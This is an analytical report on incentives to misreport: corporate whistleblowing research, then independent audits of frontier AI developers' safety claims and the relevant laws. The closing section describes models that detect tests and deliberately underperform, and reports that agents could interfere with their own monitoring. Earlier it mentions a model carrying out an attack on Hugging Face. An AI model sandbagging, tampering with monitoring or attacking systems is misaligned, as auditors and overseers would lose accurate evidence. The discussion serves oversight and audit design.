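The last column of an incentive audit matters because the people best placed to expose a false figure usually work for the organisation. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed it. In the Enron case, they credited the *Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistle-blower.

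People or organisations outside the company's management and board exposed 152 of the cases. Employees, whom the researchers counted in that group, accounted for 17 per cent, the largest share. Investors betting on a fall in the share price accounted for about 15 per cent, journalists and industry regulators for 13 per cent each, external auditors for about 10 per cent and the SEC for 7 per cent. The cases include only frauds that were caught, and almost all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the figures cannot show who is best at detecting fraud in general.

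Among employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82 per cent said their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Some may already have been unhappy at work, and the researchers could not always tell whether a dismissal came before or after the complaint. But these employees had decided that speaking up was worth it, so colleagues who kept quiet may have expected even worse treatment.

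External auditors had a similar problem because, like the auditors in Gujarat, they depended for their income on the companies they were supposed to check. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent when someone else exposed the fraud. The auditors who exposed fraud did not win significantly more new clients to make up for the loss.

Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the US government can receive between 15 and 30 per cent of what it recovers. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so healthcare employees are more likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Three of the healthcare employees received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting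 five to ten years.

The researchers also tested some other features that set healthcare apart. Employees in regulated industries were not generally more likely to expose fraud, and the difference between healthcare and other industries remained after the researchers accounted for the number of management layers in companies. Rewards did not seem to produce many weak accusations, since a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere. However, the comparison rests on only 27 cases in which an employee spoke up.

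Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley's protections for employees had any effect, though they had only a couple of years of data after the Act. The share of frauds exposed by external auditors rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The researchers link this rise to a new auditing standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. In a 2010 summary of the research, they proposed extending whistleblower rewards to corporate fraud more generally. Congress introduced such rewards later that year in the Dodd-Frank Act.

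### Share options and silence

Companies can also give employees a financial reason to keep quiet. Suppose an accounts clerk has options to buy 2,000 shares at $20 each, and false profits have pushed the price to $30. The options are worth $20,000 if the clerk uses them now, but nothing if the clerk exposes the fraud first and the price falls to $18.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting. They studied 663 companies whose shareholders had sued them over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011 (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016). Grants averaged 2.49 per cent of a company's shares from the start of the misreporting until its discovery, compared with 1.62 per cent at other companies, according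 to CFO magazine. Fortune (2017) reported a 14 per cent increase during the alleged misreporting, which must be a different comparison.

Misreporting companies that made larger grants were also less likely to face a whistle-blower. Posner (2016) quotes average grants of 2.44 per cent of shares at those without a whistle-blower, compared with 1.37 per cent at those with one.

The larger option grants could mean that executives were buying silence. If so, the leaders who chose the grants would be largely responsible for the staff's silence. But a company might grant more options because it was growing fast or short of cash, and the staff who received them might not have known about the fraud. In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and said further research was needed to rule out other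 explanations.

Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, suggest that options may affect what staff do as well as what they report. Larger increases in staff options were associated with more manipulation of profits through real business decisions, such as cutting useful spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward, but not with more manipulation of accruals. The link was weaker where companies faced closer monitoring. These business decisions are usually lawful, so an auditor who checked only whether the accounts were accurate would not find them.

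Counting whistle-blowers can also make staff look more silent than they were. Wells Fargo employees had complained inside the bank for years, including to Tolstedt and Stumpf, but Rajgopal told Athens CEO that "no one spoke up" there because employees feared for their jobs.

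## Outside audits of AI developers' safety claims

Someone reading a system card cannot see the test logs, question the engineers or find out how many times the developer ran a test before publishing a score. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors be given this access. The auditors would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and similar groups that already test models, and these groups could gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

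### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the developer. Most developers have several models, including research models that the public never sees. A June 2026 audit of OpenAI's public products could have found good safeguards and still missed the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

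Audit results can also go out of date within days. A developer might give a model a new tool or loosen a filter after the auditors leave, and the model could then do things they never tested. The paper therefore recommends that every audit list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse when those conditions change.

Auditors would also look at computing hardware and governance. A large amount of unexplained computing might mean the developer has trained a model it did not disclose. Governance covers who approves a release, who writes the safety documents and what incentives those writers have, so an incentive audit would fit under governance.

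### What each level of access can show

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can use | What they could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between policy and paperwork | Any deliberate concealment, and paperwork that does not match what staff do |
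| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, computing records, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | Carelessness, and a developer publishing only its best results | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
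| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, but that levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

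Auditors at the two lower levels can catch errors but probably not fraud. A level 1 audit that finds nothing wrong is some evidence that the model lacks an obvious dangerous ability, but almost no evidence about whether a manager told staff to leave out a bad result, because the auditors largely take the company's word for what it did. Level 2 is the lowest level at which auditors could start to work out who was responsible for a misleading score.

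### Audit cards

Readers also need to know the conditions under which an auditor worked. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard record of those conditions, either as a separate document or as part of a system card. An audit card states:

- who the auditors are, and their expertise and background
- what they tested, and when the result will be out of date
- how they tested it, and what the scores mean
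- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

On each point, the auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of the work.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why readers might want such a card. OpenAI limited the dates that METR examined and gave it free access to an OpenAI model, of which METR used about $400,000 worth, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Readers need to know these facts to judge METR's findings, even though they don't make the findings wrong.

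Developers and testers often leave out details of how evaluations were done. Staufer and colleagues read 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. Only seven specified the testers' access and resources, and only three gave details of how the organisation chose its testers, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Even those three mostly described people hired for comparison with the model. None of the reports specified what would make its results obsolete.

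The researchers scored how much each report disclosed, not how good the testing was, so a report that disclosed having no outside review could get full marks for review. An auditor can also lie on an audit card, but a false statement about who paid for an audit is easier to disprove than a vague impression of independence.

### Checking one claim: a model below the danger threshold

In an invented case, a developer reports in its system card that its new model completed 44 of 100 hacking tasks with safeguards switched off. The developer's safety framework requires extra protection at 50. The auditor, who has level 2 access, first records the exact model, tools, number of attempts and framework version the claim refers to.

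The auditor recomputes the score by marking the raw record of each attempt again, without looking at the developer's marks. The total matches the published 44, so nobody invented the number or added it up wrongly.

The test team's folder contains one run. To list every run, the auditor checks the company's computing records, which the test team cannot edit, and finds five complete runs of the same model with the same settings. They scored 44, 48, 51, 52 and 55, an average of 50, and the developer published the lowest score.

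Chance alone can produce a spread like this. If a model has an even chance of completing each task, its score will typically vary by about 5 points from run to run, and the lowest of five runs will average about 44. A developer can therefore get a model under the threshold by running the test repeatedly and choosing the lowest score.

The team might have had a good reason to discard four runs, such as a faulty test computer. The auditor checks whether anyone recorded the fault before seeing the scores, and whether the team looked just as hard for faults in the run that scored 44.

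**Checking for changes to the rules**

The threshold has always been 50, but on 12 March, two days after the five runs finished, somebody changed the marking rules so that an attack counted only if it worked twice in a row. Under the old rule, the five runs averaged 57.

The new rule may be better, since an attack that works once could be a fluke. The auditor asks who proposed it and whether the developer also used it to rescore its older models. If the developer applied the rule only to the model it was about to release, the change looks much more suspicious. The auditor would ask similar questions if the developer had raised the threshold after the results came in.

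The auditor confirms that this is the model the developer plans to release, then runs the same tasks four times under the new rule. The average is 51, but with only four runs it could easily be off by 5 either way, so the auditor cannot say that the model is over the threshold. The developer's claim that it is under is also unsupported, and the system card should have said so.

The auditor also tries 100 new tasks that the developer has never seen, and the model completes 65. Either the new tasks are easier or the model did worse on the ones it recognised. Running an older model on both sets would help show which. If the older model scores about the same on both, the new tasks are probably not easier.

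The auditor speaks to each engineer without a manager present. One says she sent all five scores to her manager. The manager says he thought the system card needed only one. The card's editing history shows that his first draft included all five, and that he deleted four after meeting with the executive in charge of the launch.

The auditor examines deadlines, pay and objections. The company had already promised the model to customers for 16 March, and the manager would lose a bonus if it was late. Another engineer had objected in writing to publishing one score, and somebody had overruled him. The auditor finds out who read the objection and what happened to the engineer afterwards.

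Responsibility depends on what happened at that meeting. If the executive told the manager to delete the scores, she directed the misreporting. If she had read the objection and said only that the launch date could not move, he misreported under pressure. If she knew nothing about the other runs and the manager wanted his bonus, he probably acted independently. The logs would be identical in all three cases.

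With only level 1 access, the auditor would probably have discovered that its own average was higher than the published score, but not why.

### Laws and pledges as of December 2026

Some of these measures apply to developers, and others to the people who audit them.

| Measure | When it applies | Main requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
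| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and give regulators information on request | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
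| California's SB 813 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None for developers. Auditors can apply for official designation | Loss of designation |
| California's AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Auditors must register and meet standards of independence | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
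| Embedded evaluators | Pledged September 2026 | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | None specified |

### California's ban on false safety statements

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text. The penalties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A late safety report like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro could now lead to a penalty.

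A developer can still rewrite its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore raise a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

The ban on false statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a developer that unknowingly publishes a score an engineer falsified. It could also tempt leaders to avoid learning about problems, but a company whose executives ignored warnings would have a weaker defence because it would be harder to show that its statement was reasonable. In the invented case, publishing only the 44 would be hard to defend if the executive knew about the other four scores.

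Lawmakers added this exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would also have required outside audits. Anthropic has committed to spend an average of about $1 million every seven and a half minutes on purchases and leases in the next year, so the penalty alone is unlikely to make a large developer delay a launch. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and he or she could do more damage by making the developer's internal messages public.

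### Protection for staff who speak up

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and from using contracts to silence them. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns, send them monthly updates, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least every three months. They do not have to pass a report to an officer or director whom the employee has accused. An executive who had received several of these reports would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

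Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the law protects too few people. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many other staff. She also objects that a "catastrophic" risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and that the law does not specify whether an employee who wins can recover lost pay.

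Her criticism of the threshold matters less for false safety scores, because an employee can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, and a materially false statement in a system card could be such a breach. A test engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the developer had broken the law, but would not have to predict 50 deaths. The engineer would probably count as a covered employee. A salesperson who overheard the manager discussing the deleted scores probably would not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

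### Europe, New York and the voluntary pledges

The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, and it can test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information. The largest fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

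Developers can also sign the EU's code of practice, which helps them show that they comply with the law. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must use independent outside evaluators if they can find qualified ones. Meta had not signed the code when they wrote.

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date of New York's RAISE Act. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act mainly concerns what developers write down and report.

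Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump, but nobody can enforce it in court. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a team choose which scores to publish, instead of reconstructing the choice months later. But the evaluator may become friendly with the staff, and a developer that can end the arrangement at any time has some power over what the evaluator says.

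### Rules for the auditors

California's two laws of September 2026 concern the auditors. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" but does not require any developer to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers still have a modest reason to pay for an audit, because if someone sues them over harm from their AI, the court can consider an audit that met the state's standards, though the audit does not settle the case.

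AB 1405 requires anyone selling the audits it covers to register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek a job with the company during an audit or take on work where a financial interest would impair its independence. The public can report misconduct by registered auditors, and auditing firms may not punish whistleblowing employees. These rules affect the auditor's incentives but do not change the bonus of the manager who deleted four scores.

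### Which measures reach incentives

SB 53's publishing rules mainly cover documents, and do not require a developer to disclose who would lose a bonus if a launch was late or who overruled an objection. Its whistleblower rules affect incentives by making it less risky to speak up. The EU's fines are large enough to affect a company's decisions, but the company pays them, so an executive might still gain personally from a false score. An embedded evaluator or a level 2 auditor could examine deadlines and pay if the developer gave them access.

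Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 adds some pressure on individuals. The company must disclose its top executives' pay every year, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify its financial reports. If a false safety claim misled investors, shareholders could sue and the SEC could act. A fall in the share price may be the main harm under securities law, though SB 53 does not count it as damage. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff who report fraud against shareholders, and Luskin notes that its remedies include back pay with interest.

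Anthropic's financial auditors do not test its models, and its executives' certificates do not cover system cards. The rules on recovering executives' pay will probably not help much either. They cover only pay tied to financial results, and most of the executives' pay is shares earned by staying at the company, so an executive could approve a misleading safety score and keep all of those shares.

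### Paying the auditor

Critics of private auditing can point to Enron, whose auditors earned large fees from the company they were checking. California's SB 813 prevents a developer from making payment depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may go easy on it in the hope of being hired again. The changes that made auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment included no longer letting companies choose or pay their auditors.

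Brundage and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry could pay instead. An insurer that has to cover the damage has reason to want an accurate audit. They do not recommend one model, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between an auditing firm and a developer.

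### Too few auditors

When the paper came out, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in the developers. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but allowing other team members to own them if they disclose it. This compromise is risky, but excluding everyone with shares might leave too few people who understand the systems.

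Training academics and borrowing specialists from security firms would provide more auditors. If governments required thorough audits of every developer immediately, auditors might rush the work and approve whatever they received. That is a reason to introduce requirements gradually, but California's register will not be compulsory until 2029, and developers will release many models before then.

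### Secrets, and tests that nobody agrees on

Developers have good reasons to protect their models and research. According to the paper, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, use its computers and publish only a summary. Companies preparing for a merger already share sensitive information in similar ways. The public would then have to trust that the auditor's summary was fair, so the auditor's independence would matter even more.

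Experts still disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities, so an official audit of a poor test could make people more confident than they should be. However, much of the audit of the invented developer did not depend on having the best test. The auditor could establish that the company had hidden four runs and changed the marking rule after seeing the results, even if experts disagreed about the hacking tasks. Those checks would not have caught a weak test that the company reported honestly, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own tests.

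### Models that behave differently under test

A model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms could mislead the developer and the auditor in the same way. In the invented case, it would lower all five of the developer's scores and all four of the auditor's. Repeating the tests does not help if the model underperforms every time.

Auditors with deeper access could read the model's reasoning, study its internal workings, or train it briefly on similar tasks and check whether its score rises by more than so little training could explain. They could also compare its test results with its behaviour in ordinary use. Level 1 auditors can use fewer of these methods, and none is certain to work.

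In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being capable of very sophisticated scheming to undermine audits. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI had reported by early October that its agents could interfere with its monitoring. Auditors who rely on logs, as they did for most of the checks on the invented developer, now have to establish that the model could not have changed those logs.
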